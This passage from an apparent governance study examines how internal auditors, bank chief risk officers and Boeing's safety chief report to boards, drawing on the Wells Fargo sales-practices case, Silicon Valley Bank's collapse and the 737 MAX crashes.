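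The procedure has some value because it forces the disagreement into the open, and the assessor's final report goes to the board, so directors can't easily forget what they refused. But an employee has to state in writing that the directors and executives above him or her are falling short. An auditor whose position is weak has the most reason to do this and also risks the most.

The IIA gives auditors slides that explain the board's role in 15 minutes or less, apparently because it knows directors may be impatient. The only version for senior management takes 30 minutes, because the IIA thinks a shorter one would leave out too much about management's role.

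### Banks and Britain

American bank supervisors have gone further. In a 2003 joint policy statement, they described the ideal as an internal audit manager who reports only to the audit committee, even on administrative matters. They accepted that many banks would use dual reporting, but preferred that the administrative line run to the chief executive and that the finance chief have no part in overseeing internal audit. In 2013 the Federal Reserve told banks with more than $10 billion in assets that the audit committee should document its reasons if the administrative line ran to anyone other than the chief executive. The following year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidelines under which the boards of large banks, or their audit committees, approve the audit head's appointment, removal and pay.

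These documents largely overlap with the Standards, but a bank has a stronger incentive to follow them because its supervisors send examiners who can ask to see the audit committee's reasons and criticise the bank if there are none. No comparable authority oversees a board outside banking that ignores the IIA's conditions.

Britain's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors is also stricter than its international parent. Under its voluntary 2024 *Internal Audit Code of Practice*, the head of internal audit should report mainly to the chair of the audit committee, and any second reporting line should be to the chief executive. The chair should also set the audit head's objectives and judge the results, which removes much of the executive influence that the international Standards allow. The separate UK Corporate Governance Code lets a listed company do without internal audit if its annual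 report explains why it has none and how it gets assurance instead, an explanation Nasdaq does not require.

Ordinary American practice is closer to the looser texts. The IIA's yearly surveys of North American audit heads have tended to show that those at listed companies report functionally to the audit committee or board, and that most of them report administratively to the chief financial officer, whom the bank supervisors wanted to exclude from that role.

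## Wells Fargo, and studies of what auditors tell boards

Unlike Cynthia Cooper, David Julian answered to the chair of the board's audit committee. He was chief auditor of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, and regularly presented to its directors. Thousands of the bank's employees still spent years opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Some 5,300 of them lost their jobs over about five years for this and similar abuses, but the directors learned that total only in September 2016, when the bank settled with the authorities.

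Both main accounts of the case come from interested parties. Wells Fargo's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) after their law firm conducted 100 interviews, and they were partly judging themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had supervised the bank throughout, later brought a case against Julian and ruled on it itself in the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). Julian's lawyers alleged in 2021 that the directors' report was fundamentally compromised, according to American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look*. Still, the two accounts largely agree on what the auditors did and differ mostly on how much blame the auditors deserve.

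### A well-placed auditor

Julian became Wells Fargo's chief auditor in 2012. He had to give the audit committee a report every quarter and an annual assessment of how well the whole company managed risk. He probably reported administratively to the chief executive. When he went on leave in 2018, the bank announced in *Chief Administrative Officer and Chief Auditor begin leaves of absence* that internal audit would "continue" to report to the committee, and administratively to the chief executive. Because the bank's shares traded on the NYSE, the committee also had to meet the internal auditors separately from management.

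His department had far more staff than Cooper's. It had about 1,100 people, or roughly one for every 240 employees, while WorldCom had one for every 3,111. The audit committee met about 80 times between January 2009 and September 2016, or more than ten times a year. Its chair in 2015 mentioned in a letter to the SEC on the committee's behalf that he had been chief executive of Deloitte's global accounting network. A lack of staff, meetings or financial expertise is unlikely to explain what followed.

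### What the auditors knew

The trouble was in Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, which had more than 6,000 branches. Its head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her finance chief set yearly sales goals that they expected only half the regions to meet, and managers ranked employees against those goals. Under this pressure, staff opened accounts and moved money without customers' permission, and changed customers' phone numbers on file so that the bank's quality surveys couldn't reach them. The bank called these "sales integrity" violations.

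Warnings had reached internal audit long before Julian ran it. In August 2004 the bank's investigators reported that employees felt they couldn't meet their goals "without gaming the system", and recommended reducing or dropping the goals. They sent the report to the chief auditor at the time, among others. Wells Fargo's directors found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. In July 2012 Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They didn't follow up, and one later said he had assumed Bacon was dealing with it.

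Julian saw much of this himself. In March 2013 investigators told a committee he sat on that sales integrity was their second most common type of case, and in August they told it there were cases in every region. The Los Angeles Times published two articles on the subject that autumn and winter. Julian told the OCC that he began to understand the "larger, systemic nature" of the problem after the first article. He raised it with management that October, in the committee of executives that ranked the company's risks.

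### Checking the alarm

In December 2013 the auditors examined the team that investigated allegations of improper sales, and rated its work "Effective". They later told the directors' lawyers that they were comfortable with this rating because the bank was catching violators and dismissing them. By that reasoning, a rise in dismissals would be a sign that the controls were working. The auditors had tested whether the bank detected violations, which it constantly did, but hadn't asked why there were so many.

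Their work on pay had a similar gap. In 2012 they reviewed the incentive plans for branch staff and concluded that customer service and sales quality balanced the emphasis on volume. They based this mainly on reading the plans and didn't interview any bankers about how the plans affected them. One member of the audit staff said that the business units and the risk department, the first and second lines, were responsible for judging how the plans worked in practice. Others said that the business itself was responsible for finding the root causes of misconduct. That is a recognisable interpretation of the Three Lines Model, but it depended on a second line that could find out what was happening in the branches. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, relied for his view of the Community Bank on its group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, who worked for Tolstedt, so both corporate departments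 depended on the Community Bank's account of itself.

The OCC accepted that the 2013 audit was enough for that year, but it objected to the auditors' work in the next three. In 2014 they looked at sales by telephone and online, but not in branches. The one audit they planned for 2015 that would have covered sales practices in branches was a review of how the bank opened accounts. In October 2015 Paul McLinko, the executive who ran audits of the Community Bank, approved removing sales practices from that review. He didn't tell Julian until March 2016. The audit committee read in July 2015 that the audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices", and it read the same words in November and February, after McLinko had approved the change.

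McLinko's dealings with the people he audited may explain some of this. He told his team that he wanted Tolstedt and Russ Anderson to "consider us more of a partner" than an auditor. He promised them no surprises in the committee's reports, and Russ Anderson's edits to a draft audit report made it into the final version. Julian reported to the directors, but he depended on McLinko for much of what he could tell them about the branches. Reporting to the board protects only the head of audit, and executives can still win over the staff below.

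### What the directors heard

Wells Fargo's audit committee had been receiving information about sales misconduct since at least 2002. The information came in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, which grouped sales misconduct with embezzlement, expense fraud and tellers who fudged their cash drawers. From 2013 the committee's papers opened with a page of highlights, but in 2013 those highlights never mentioned sales misconduct. A director who read everything could have found the subject, but would have had no particular reason to focus on it.

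In February 2014, after the newspaper articles, management told the board that sales practices were a significant risk. The directors still did not know how large the problem was or what had caused it, and they had no independent opinion on whether the fixes were working. Internal audit was responsible for giving them that opinion.

Julian's reports were reassuring. In April 2014 he presented an assessment that rated the Community Bank's risk management satisfactory. In February 2015 the auditors told the committee that they had audited sales practices, sales conduct and cross-selling (selling more products to existing customers) during 2014 and had nothing to report, which was true of the areas they had examined.

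The most damaging meeting was on 19 May 2015, two weeks after the Los Angeles city attorney had sued the bank. The board's risk committee wanted to know how many employees had been dismissed. A draft of management's presentation gave the figure as about 1 percent of staff in the regional bank, but someone removed it during a conference call, most likely at Russ Anderson's urging. Instead, the directors heard of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. Internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. At the same meeting, according to a colleague's testimony and the company secretary's handwritten notes, Julian said that his auditors had worked on sales practices and found nothing systemic. Several directors left believing that the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

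By October 2015, Julian's department thought that the management of sales-practice risk needed improvement. An OCC examiner testified that the department did not share this opinion with anyone outside it that year. In 2016, Julian was a non-voting member of a committee that advised the chief executive and the board on whether to cut executives' bonuses for poor risk management. The committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's bonus by 4 percent, or $9,100. The OCC found no evidence that Julian had mentioned his department's opinion, a consultant's critical report, or the OCC's own five formal criticisms. He first gave the board a "weak" rating for sales-practice risk in May 2017, after the bank had abolished its sales goals.

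Loughlin testified that he couldn't recall Julian raising serious concerns about sales misconduct with the board before October 2016. His testimony is telling but incomplete evidence, because he was an executive and wouldn't have attended a private session between Julian and the audit committee. The written reports are better evidence. If Julian had been warning directors in private while praising the Community Bank in his written reports, some director would probably have said so in 2017.

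The directors accepted part of the blame. They concluded that they should have demanded concrete plans with measures of progress instead of accepting assurances that the abuses were subsiding. They also concluded that they should have pushed the chief executive harder to replace Tolstedt. They cancelled the 2016 bonuses of Julian and seven other senior executives, but said little about Julian himself.

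### Julian's defence and the penalty

Julian argued that the board already knew about the problem, from him or from others, and that "escalation ad nauseum" had no benefit. The OCC answered that the misconduct went on for nearly four years, so the situation required inundating the board. Neither position seems quite right. Repeating in 2015 that sales practices were a high risk would have added little to what management was already reporting. But internal audit's reports didn't mention that nobody independent had tested account opening in the branches, and only internal audit could have told the directors this. The directors' prior knowledge also wouldn't excuse telling them that the auditors had found nothing systemic, even if it excused silence.

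Julian also defended monitoring the Community Bank's activity while it was changing its controls, instead of testing controls that would soon be out of date. Auditors do this routinely, and the OCC agreed that it can be sensible. But the OCC objected that a business can always be changing something, so an auditor who waits for it to settle may never test it. Julian maintained that only the IIA's professional standards should apply and that he had met them. The OCC treated those standards as a baseline for auditors in general and judged him by its own handbook and its rules for large banks.

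Julian's best evidence was a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that "management is the issue", that the failure was not in internal audit's coverage, and that by concentrating on audit the agency was giving management a free ride. Julian described the email in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, where he also accused the agency of pursuing him to hide its own poor supervision. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had failed to act in time. But the examiner sent the email five months before McLinko narrowed the one branch audit, and Julian's own statements weaken his case. Days after the settlements, he wrote that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did". In 2018 he testified that he wasn't claiming audit had done enough. He told American Banker that this was hindsight, and that a mistake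 somewhere among 1,100 people didn't mean he had failed to supervise them.

In January 2020 the OCC sought a $2 million penalty from Julian. It raised the demand to $7 million after he refused to settle, which he calls retaliation. An administrative law judge heard the case over 38 days and recommended the $7 million penalty. In its final decision of 14 January 2025, the OCC imposed that penalty and a cease-and-desist order, but not the industry ban the judge had preferred. It found that Julian had been reckless in failing to plan audits of the misconduct, failing to alert the board, and keeping quiet about bonuses.

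Julian appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the case settled before the court ruled. On 25 April 2025 the OCC (2025) announced that he would pay $100,000, or 1.4 percent of the original penalty, and accept a personal cease-and-desist order. McLinko's penalty fell from $1.5 million to $50,000. RegReport's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order resulting from sales practice misconduct* (2025) reports that in November a new consent order replaced the ban and $10 million penalty that the agency had imposed on Russ Anderson. The agency still says its action against Julian was fully supported, while he regards the settlement as a win. No independent court has decided whether he was culpable, but the audit plans and committee reports don't depend on that.

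### Experiments and surveys

WorldCom's auditors exposed the fraud despite a poor reporting line, while Wells Fargo's reassured the board despite having a good one. Famous scandals include both kinds of case, so studies of larger numbers of auditors are more useful evidence. There isn't a lot of this research, and much of it concerns accounting.

Norman, Rose and Rose tested the effect of the reporting line in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud in a hypothetical case. The researchers varied how risky the facts were and whether the auditor would report to management or to the audit committee. Auditors reporting to the committee gave lower risk ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if a line to the board made auditors franker. The researchers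 concluded that the ratings were lower because auditors saw more personal danger in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management.

The researchers set the reporting line themselves, so the difference can't come from better-run companies choosing better lines. But nobody's career depended on the answer, and the participants had no history with the directors they were supposedly addressing. An auditor who had met the same committee chair alone every quarter for three years might behave differently. The comparison also doesn't account for whether the rating reaches the board. A frank rating sent to the finance chief may go no further, and a slightly softened one that reaches the board could still be more useful to directors.

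Management can stop auditors from reporting a finding. For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller surveyed 494 chief audit executives in North America. Of these, 55 percent said they had been directed at least once to omit or significantly change an important finding, and 17 percent said this had happened three or more times. About half had been told to avoid a high-risk area, and almost a third had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

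These figures may overstate the problem, because people who have faced pressure are probably more likely to answer such a survey, and a manager who asks for a finding to be reworded may think it is wrong. Auditors who were told to drop a finding also did not necessarily drop it. But even if the true share were half as large, pressure of this kind would be an ordinary part of the job. The survey also covered a period when most audit heads at listed companies already had a functional reporting line to the board.

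The remaining studies compare real companies. Abbott, Parker and Peters, in *Serving Two Masters* (2010), surveyed large American companies and found that internal auditors spent more of their budget on internal controls when the audit committee had more oversight of them relative to management. This fits WorldCom, where auditors who answered to Sullivan mostly did operational work. But the oversight may not have caused the difference, since a board that cares about controls will probably both supervise its auditors closely and ask for more work on controls.

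In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott and three colleagues used 189 survey responses from heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies for the 2009 financial year to test whether companies with independent and competent auditors had more reliable accounts. They judged reliability partly by how far a company's accounting adjustments departed from what its business would lead one to expect. The benefit appeared when auditors had both qualities. This makes sense, since an independent auditor who doesn't know where to look has nothing to tell the board, and an expert under management's control may not be able to report what they find. Wells Fargo's auditors arguably had formal independence but weren't willing to ask why staff were cheating.

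Matthew Ege used confidential data on internal audit departments for *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015). Companies whose departments scored higher on an overall measure of quality were less likely to have a known case of management misconduct, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Competence alone showed the same pattern. After misconduct came to light, companies tended to improve their departments. The results are encouraging for internal audit as a whole but are weaker evidence about reporting lines, which are only one part of quality. They also cover only misconduct that someone caught. Good auditors might expose more misconduct as well as deter it, in which case the real deterrent effect would be larger than the measured one.

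Private access has been studied less. Khelil, Hussainey and Noubbigh surveyed and interviewed chief audit executives in Tunisia for *Audit committee–internal audit interaction and moral courage* (2016). They found that executives with private access to the audit committee showed more moral courage, which they defined roughly as a readiness to do the right thing professionally despite the personal risk. This is the closest the research comes to testing the private session, and the result is consistent with what the stock exchange assumed in 2002. However, courage could lead to private access, because a brave auditor is more likely to insist on seeing the directors alone. Courage is also hard to measure by questionnaire, and a result from Tunisian companies may not apply to a large American bank.

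Roussy and Rodrigue's *Internal Audit: Is the 'Third Line of Defense' Effective as a Form of Governance?* (2018), a more recent study, has findings that resemble the Wells Fargo case. It examined how chief audit executives account for their year's work to the audit committee, and found that they used impression management, which means trying to control how others see them. The study was exploratory and can't show how common this is. But auditors have an incentive to make themselves look good, because the committee that receives their report also judges their performance.

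The studies seem to support the functional reporting line to the board more strongly as a way to direct what auditors examine than as a way to get candid opinions from them. The correlations are consistent with boards steering auditors towards important controls, but the one experiment suggests that auditors may then give those boards a more guarded opinion of what they found.

### Caution in front of the board

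Auditors have reason to be less frank with the directors who are supposed to protect them than with managers. Telling a manager that a risk is high usually starts a discussion about how to fix it, whereas telling the audit committee can sound like an accusation against that manager. The directors may order an investigation, and if it finds little, the auditor still has to work with the executives, who may also influence the auditor's pay and next job. It is reasonable for an auditor in that position to want stronger evidence before telling the committee that a risk is high than before saying so to a manager.

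Past reports add to the problem, because each clean rating makes a later bad one more embarrassing to deliver, especially to people who read the earlier ones. By 2015 Wells Fargo's auditors had rated the relevant controls effective for years, and had twice called the Community Bank's culture "Strong". Telling the directors that the problem was systemic may have led them to ask why they hadn't heard this earlier. There is no direct evidence that this is why Julian's reports stayed positive.

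Directors can make it easier for auditors to speak early. One way is to treat worries separately from findings, so that an auditor can say "I don't like the look of this and can't prove anything yet" without setting off an investigation. The private session is the natural place for that, provided the directors respond in proportion. They might ask what the auditor would examine next with ten more people, or help obtain a missing record. A chair could also say that lowering an old rating is a sign of good work.

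Directors can also ask questions that a cautious auditor can answer without accusing anyone. Asking whether controls are effective invites a rating, which is easier to soften than a table listing the company's highest risks with the date and place of the last test of each. The space beside branch sales practices would have been blank for all of 2014 and 2015. Directors could ask at every meeting which audits had been reduced, delayed or dropped since the last one, and who had approved the change. They could ask the auditor's deputies as well, since at Wells Fargo McLinko knew the answer in November 2015 and Julian, by his own account, did not.

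## Bank chief risk officers and Silicon Valley Bank

A chief risk officer's job is closer to an AI safety head's than an internal auditor's is, because the officer helps to manage risk rather than checking how others manage it. Since 2014 the US Federal Reserve has required large banks to give this officer two bosses. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had both reporting lines on paper, but it went without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed the following March.

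### The Federal Reserve's rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (12 CFR 252.33, 2023), the board of a large bank's parent company must have a committee devoted solely to risk. An outside director must chair the committee, which must meet at least once a quarter. The chief risk officer and at least one committee member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

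The officer oversees the setting of limits on how much risk the company takes, the monitoring of whether staff keep within them, and the policies, controls and tests that make up the rest of risk management. The officer is responsible for fixing whatever isn't working and must report it, along with any new risk, to the committee, which reviews the officer's reports at least quarterly.

The only sentence on reporting lines in the Federal Reserve's rule requires the chief risk officer to "report directly to both the risk committee and chief executive officer". Unlike the IIA, the Federal Reserve doesn't separate reporting on the substance of the job from reporting on its administration, so a bank could give the chief executive as much influence as the committee. The rule also leaves open who hires and dismisses the officer, and it doesn't require private sessions, so the chief executive could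 attend every quarterly report.

The rule requires the bank to ensure that the officer's "compensation and other incentives" are consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks, but it sets no formula. A bonus that rose with the year's profit would be hard to defend, because the officer would lose money by objecting to a profitable trade. The rule doesn't require the directors to set the officer's pay themselves.

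These requirements start at $100 billion in assets, and a bank that grows past that size gets more than a year to comply. In a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations last checked in February 2026, a parallel section set the same two reporting lines and the same pay clause for parent companies with $50 billion to $100 billion. The contents page of *12 CFR Part 252* still listed this smaller tier in August 2026. For foreign banks, the text current in June 2026 requires the head of risk for American operations to report to a U.S. risk committee and to the bank's global chief risk officer, instead of the chief executive.

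### Hearing from a participant

Suppose a bank's treasurer wants to put $10 billion into long-term bonds. The chief risk officer has helped set the limit on such purchases and can object before the purchase is made. If the chief executive overrules the objection, the risk officer can tell the risk committee the same week. An internal auditor would normally check months later whether staff had calculated the risk correctly and reported any breach of the limit.

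So the directors hear sooner from the risk officer, who knows the arguments on both sides but also has a stake in the answer. If the officer set the limit too high, the bonds will fit within it, and the officer may sincerely report that all is well. A private session with the directors wouldn't help, because the officer isn't hiding anything. Someone else has to check whether the limit was sensible, and that is internal audit's job because the chief risk officer belongs to the second line.

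The Federal Reserve's rule increases this conflict by making the same person report weaknesses and fix them. An officer who tells the committee about a weakness that has lasted two years is also admitting that they haven't fixed it in that time.

### How the bank failed

SVB served technology companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital flowed into them. It put most of their deposits into long-term securities, mainly bonds, while interest rates were very low. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5 percent, and new bonds then yield 4 percent, a buyer will pay only about $80 for the old one. The bank can wait for the bond to mature, but only if its depositors keep their money in the bank. SVB's depositors were mostly businesses with balances above the limit for federal deposit insurance, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first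 sign of trouble.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and SVB expected withdrawals of over $100 billion on 10 March. California's banking regulator closed the bank that day.

The fullest account is the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023. The Federal Reserve had supervised SVB and was partly judging itself, although the staff who wrote the review had not been directly involved. The *Preface* (2023) cautions that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and took less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later reached a similar diagnosis. It lists concentrated deposits, growth without adequate controls, and management's failure to heed early signs of market risk among the main causes.

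### What the risk committee knew

SVB measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect its interest income over the next year, and the other estimated the effect on the long-run value of its assets minus its liabilities. Higher rates would improve the first measure, because SVB would earn more on its loans while paying depositors little, but they would worsen the second, because its bonds would lose value.

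SVB had intermittently exceeded its own limits on the second measure since 2017. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, the board's risk committee received reports of this, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew.

Under SVB's *Risk Committee Charter* (2022), the committee consisted by default of the chair of the board and the chairs of its audit, compensation, credit, finance and governance committees. The people who led every part of the board's work therefore received the reports, so this does not seem to be the usual problem of executives withholding information from directors.

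One reason they didn't act may be that the board had left the second measure out of its risk appetite statement, which set out how much risk it would accept. The statement included only the income measure, tested only against a gradual fall in rates. The charter required the committee to take "appropriate action" when the bank exceeded limits in that statement. This duty therefore didn't apply when the directors learned that the bank had breached its limit on the second measure.

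### Changing the model

In April 2022 SVB dealt with the breach by changing its assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank. Deposits that earn little or no interest become more valuable to a bank as rates rise, because the bank would otherwise have to borrow at the new rate, and it gains more the longer those deposits stay.

A bank might hold bonds that would lose $5 billion if interest rates rose by one percentage point. If it assumes depositors will stay for two years, it might count a gain of $2 billion on the deposits, which leaves a net loss of $3 billion. If it assumes four years, the gain is $4 billion and the net loss is only $1 billion. If the bank's limit on the net loss is $2 billion, switching from two years to four brings it back within the limit, although its bonds and customers have not changed.

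SVB supported its change with a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. The reviewers considered the new assumption unsubstantiated, because many of the deposits were recent and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The change brought the measure back within its limit only temporarily. Between March and July 2022, SVB removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, because its executives were more worried about rates falling.

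The bank did something similar with its cash. From July 2022 it had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and by the end of August it was about $18 billion short in its own test. In October it adopted new assumptions that reduced the requirement by roughly $13 billion. The reviewers couldn't establish why management made these changes. According to the *Executive Summary*, management's updates to the board did not properly highlight the cash problem until November.

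### Eight months without a chief risk officer

Laura Izurieta was SVB's chief risk officer until 29 April 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that she then moved to a non-executive role helping with the transition. She left the company in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal (2023), although Fortune (2023) dates Olson's appointment to January. SVB disclosed the gap between chief risk officers in a filing on 3 March 2023, a week before it failed.

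Izurieta doesn't seem to have lost her job for raising an alarm. In late 2021, supervisors began pointing out that SVB's programme to meet the stricter rules for large banks wasn't working. It had been running for about a year, and neither she nor the executives, the directors or the consultants they hired had noticed the problem. The supervisors and SVB both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size. Her case illustrates the weakness of a participant's report, because she was judging a programme that she was partly responsible for.

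During the gap, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. Many were new, and supervisors noted in August that they were "still completing baseline assessments". Banking Dive reported that the board's risk committee met 18 times that year, more than twice as often as before.

The law required SVB to have a chief risk officer from 1 July, when the rules for large banks began to apply to it. Supervisors could have cited the bank for not having one, but they decided not to because it was actively looking for one.

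The vacancy probably explains less about the collapse than it seems to, though it drew a lot of attention afterward. SVB had been breaching its long-run limits for years with a chief risk officer in place, and it began removing its hedges in March and changed the deposit assumption in April, before Izurieta stepped down. The vacancy is more relevant to the second half of the year, when SVB was failing its cash tests and no single officer had the standing to tell the directors that new assumptions didn't produce any cash.

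### The unused line to the board

SVB's charter went further than the Federal Reserve's rule. It had the chief risk officer report functionally to the risk committee and administratively to the chief executive, the same division the IIA recommends for auditors. The committee was responsible for hiring, evaluating, paying and dismissing the officer.

In practice, the committee used little of this power. After examining SVB's governance in early 2022, the Federal Reserve (2022) told the bank that the risk committee had held no executive sessions with the chief risk officer, and that this had contributed to an underdeveloped risk department. The risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor. In February 2022, the chief executive told supervisors that he intended to replace Izurieta.

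The board revised the charter on 21 April, eight days before Izurieta stepped down. SVB's *Risk Committee Charter* (2022) reserved time at every meeting for executive sessions with management or other guests "as needed", and called for open communication with the chief risk officer. It still didn't require the committee to meet with that officer alone. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year.

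### Internal audit at SVB

Internal audit did find some of the problems. From December 2020 it reported wrong data in the interest-rate models, poor oversight of those models and inaccurate income figures. But the reviewers concluded that it lacked "the internal stature to drive remediation".

Internal audit's coverage was also thin. In November 2021 supervisors found that both internal audit and the independent risk staff were doing too little to check how SVB managed its cash. In May 2022 they found that internal audit didn't challenge management enough or give the audit committee sufficient, timely reports. That August the Federal Reserve (2022) found internal audit's method too vague to identify risks in the bank's capital planning.

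In December the Federal Reserve (2022) judged Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit "not fully effective", citing weaknesses in how it ranked risks, listed what it could audit, and carried out the work. The bank's second line, risk management, had no leader for most of 2022, and its third line, internal audit, was too weak to make up for it.

### What a better line could have changed

Regular private sessions might have helped most by letting the directors judge their risk officer for themselves. In April 2020, supervisors described the risk department as immature and without enough authority. If the directors had questioned its head in private each quarter, they might have noticed her inexperience before the supervisors did and replaced her before interest rates began to rise.

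The directors could also have asked whether any breach had ended because the bank changed an assumption rather than its holdings. An honest officer could have answered easily, but might not have volunteered the information, because SVB's financial risk staff worked with the business more as collaborators than as challengers and may have believed the consultant's study. The vacancy needed a different remedy, such as a named deputy who takes over both reporting lines the day the post becomes vacant.

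A better reporting line would have done less to change the directors' priorities. The reviewers concluded that the board put short-term profit ahead of risk management and often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. Senior executives' pay depended on earnings and shareholder returns, not on any measure of risk. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Wells Fargo's auditors had reassured its board, whereas SVB's risk committee received reports of the breaches and the bank still kept its bonds.

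Supervisors had the same trouble acting on what they knew. They rated SVB's management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021, partly because its profits were strong, and first downgraded the bank in August 2022. When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as its peers had.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the supervisors had been assertive enough but had concentrated on governance and compliance processes while neglecting the financial risks that destroyed the bank. The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings partly supports this. Six concerned liquidity, which was central to the failure, but only one was specifically about interest-rate risk, and supervisors issued it four months before the bank failed. They had considered a full examination of that risk in 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 so that they could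 examine governance and liquidity first.

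## Boeing's safety chief after the 737 MAX crashes

In September 2019 Boeing made the head of its new safety organisation report to both a board committee and the chief engineer, much as the Federal Reserve's rule gives a bank's chief risk officer two bosses. The change followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, the newest version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. The first, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. In both cases, flight-control software reacted to false sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

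Boeing's directors needed to know whether a product was safe, but before the crashes they had no regular way to find out. Product safety is a different question from whether the accounts were right or the bonds too risky.

### What the directors weren't told

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf in the Delaware Court of Chancery. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed. She was deciding only whether to dismiss the suit, so she had to take the shareholders' allegations as true, though they drew heavily on the company's own board papers.

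On those facts, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mostly with other kinds of risk. The full board set aside no regular time for safety, and no rule required management to report safety problems to it, so directors heard about them when executives chose to raise them. A group of managers at Boeing reviewed safety problems, but it had no link to the board. Employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors either.

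NYSE listing rules already required Boeing's audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from management. Directors could therefore hear privately about the company's controls, but they had no similar arrangement for hearing about its aircraft.

Directors of Delaware companies are rarely liable for decisions that turn out badly, and a company can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Since a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark, Delaware courts have recognised two ways poor oversight can amount to bad faith. Directors may have made no real effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to them, or may have had such a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a claim of the first kind proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had no system for hearing about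 food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people.

Zurn reasoned similarly about Boeing. Aircraft safety was essential to the business, so directors with no means of monitoring it had arguably not tried to do their job. Managers' daily dealings with the aviation regulator did not excuse the directors, because a company can satisfy its regulator while its board ignores safety. At this early stage of the case, she also accepted that the directors had ignored a warning when they treated the first crash largely as a public relations and legal problem.

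According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, so no court decided after a trial whether they had acted in bad faith. The court's earlier decision still gives other boards a strong reason to create a channel for safety information, but it sets a low standard for that channel. A board that sets one up in good faith and gets poor information from it will probably escape liability. The decision does not require boards to have a safety chief who reports to them or to meet privately with that person.

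### Beth Pasztor's two lines

In April 2019, Boeing's board began its own review of how the company designed aircraft. On 25 September Boeing (2019) announced the results, along with a permanent board committee, the Aerospace Safety Committee. Its chairman was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer, and its other two members were the chief executive of an electricity company and a former chief executive of an airline. The board recommended a new Product and Services Safety organisation that would report to both senior executives and the committee.

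Five days later Boeing (2019) named Beth Pasztor to lead it. She would "report jointly" to the committee and to Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer. Her organisation would review all aspects of product safety and investigate anonymous safety concerns and cases of undue pressure on staff. She would also oversee the accident investigators, the company's safety review boards, and the employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegates much of its certification work to these employees, who must act independently of Boeing while they do it.

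Pasztor's role combined second-line and third-line work, because it included both helping to run the safety process and investigating complaints about it.

Having Pasztor report to Hyslop, the chief engineer, had some merit. In the same reorganisation, the board had all of Boeing's engineers report to him, so an engineer who found a flaw in a late project would depend less on the manager who had promised the delivery date. But if Pasztor thought a design was unsafe, she would be criticising the work of her boss's department, much like an audit head who reports to the finance chief. Hyslop also led some of the safety review boards that she was supposed to oversee.

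Pasztor had worked at Boeing for 34 years and had been vice president for safety, security and compliance in its commercial aircraft division, which built the MAX. The committee would therefore probably want to ask her about safety arrangements she had helped run. Her background isn't evidence that she had done anything wrong, and an outsider would have taken years to learn what she knew.

Boeing's two announcements left out most of what the IIA's division of duties would settle, including whether the committee or Hyslop would approve the safety chief's plan of work, set her pay or decide on her removal. They also didn't mention private sessions. Joint reporting works well enough while the committee and Hyslop agree, but a safety chief needs to know beforehand whose decision stands if they disagree.

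### A more senior post in 2021

In January 2021 Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, gave it to Michael Delaney, and placed the Product and Services Safety organisation in his office. Boeing (2022) describes the office as separate from day-to-day business operations. Delaney sat on the Executive Council with the company's other top executives, and he "reports regularly" to the board safety committee and the full board.

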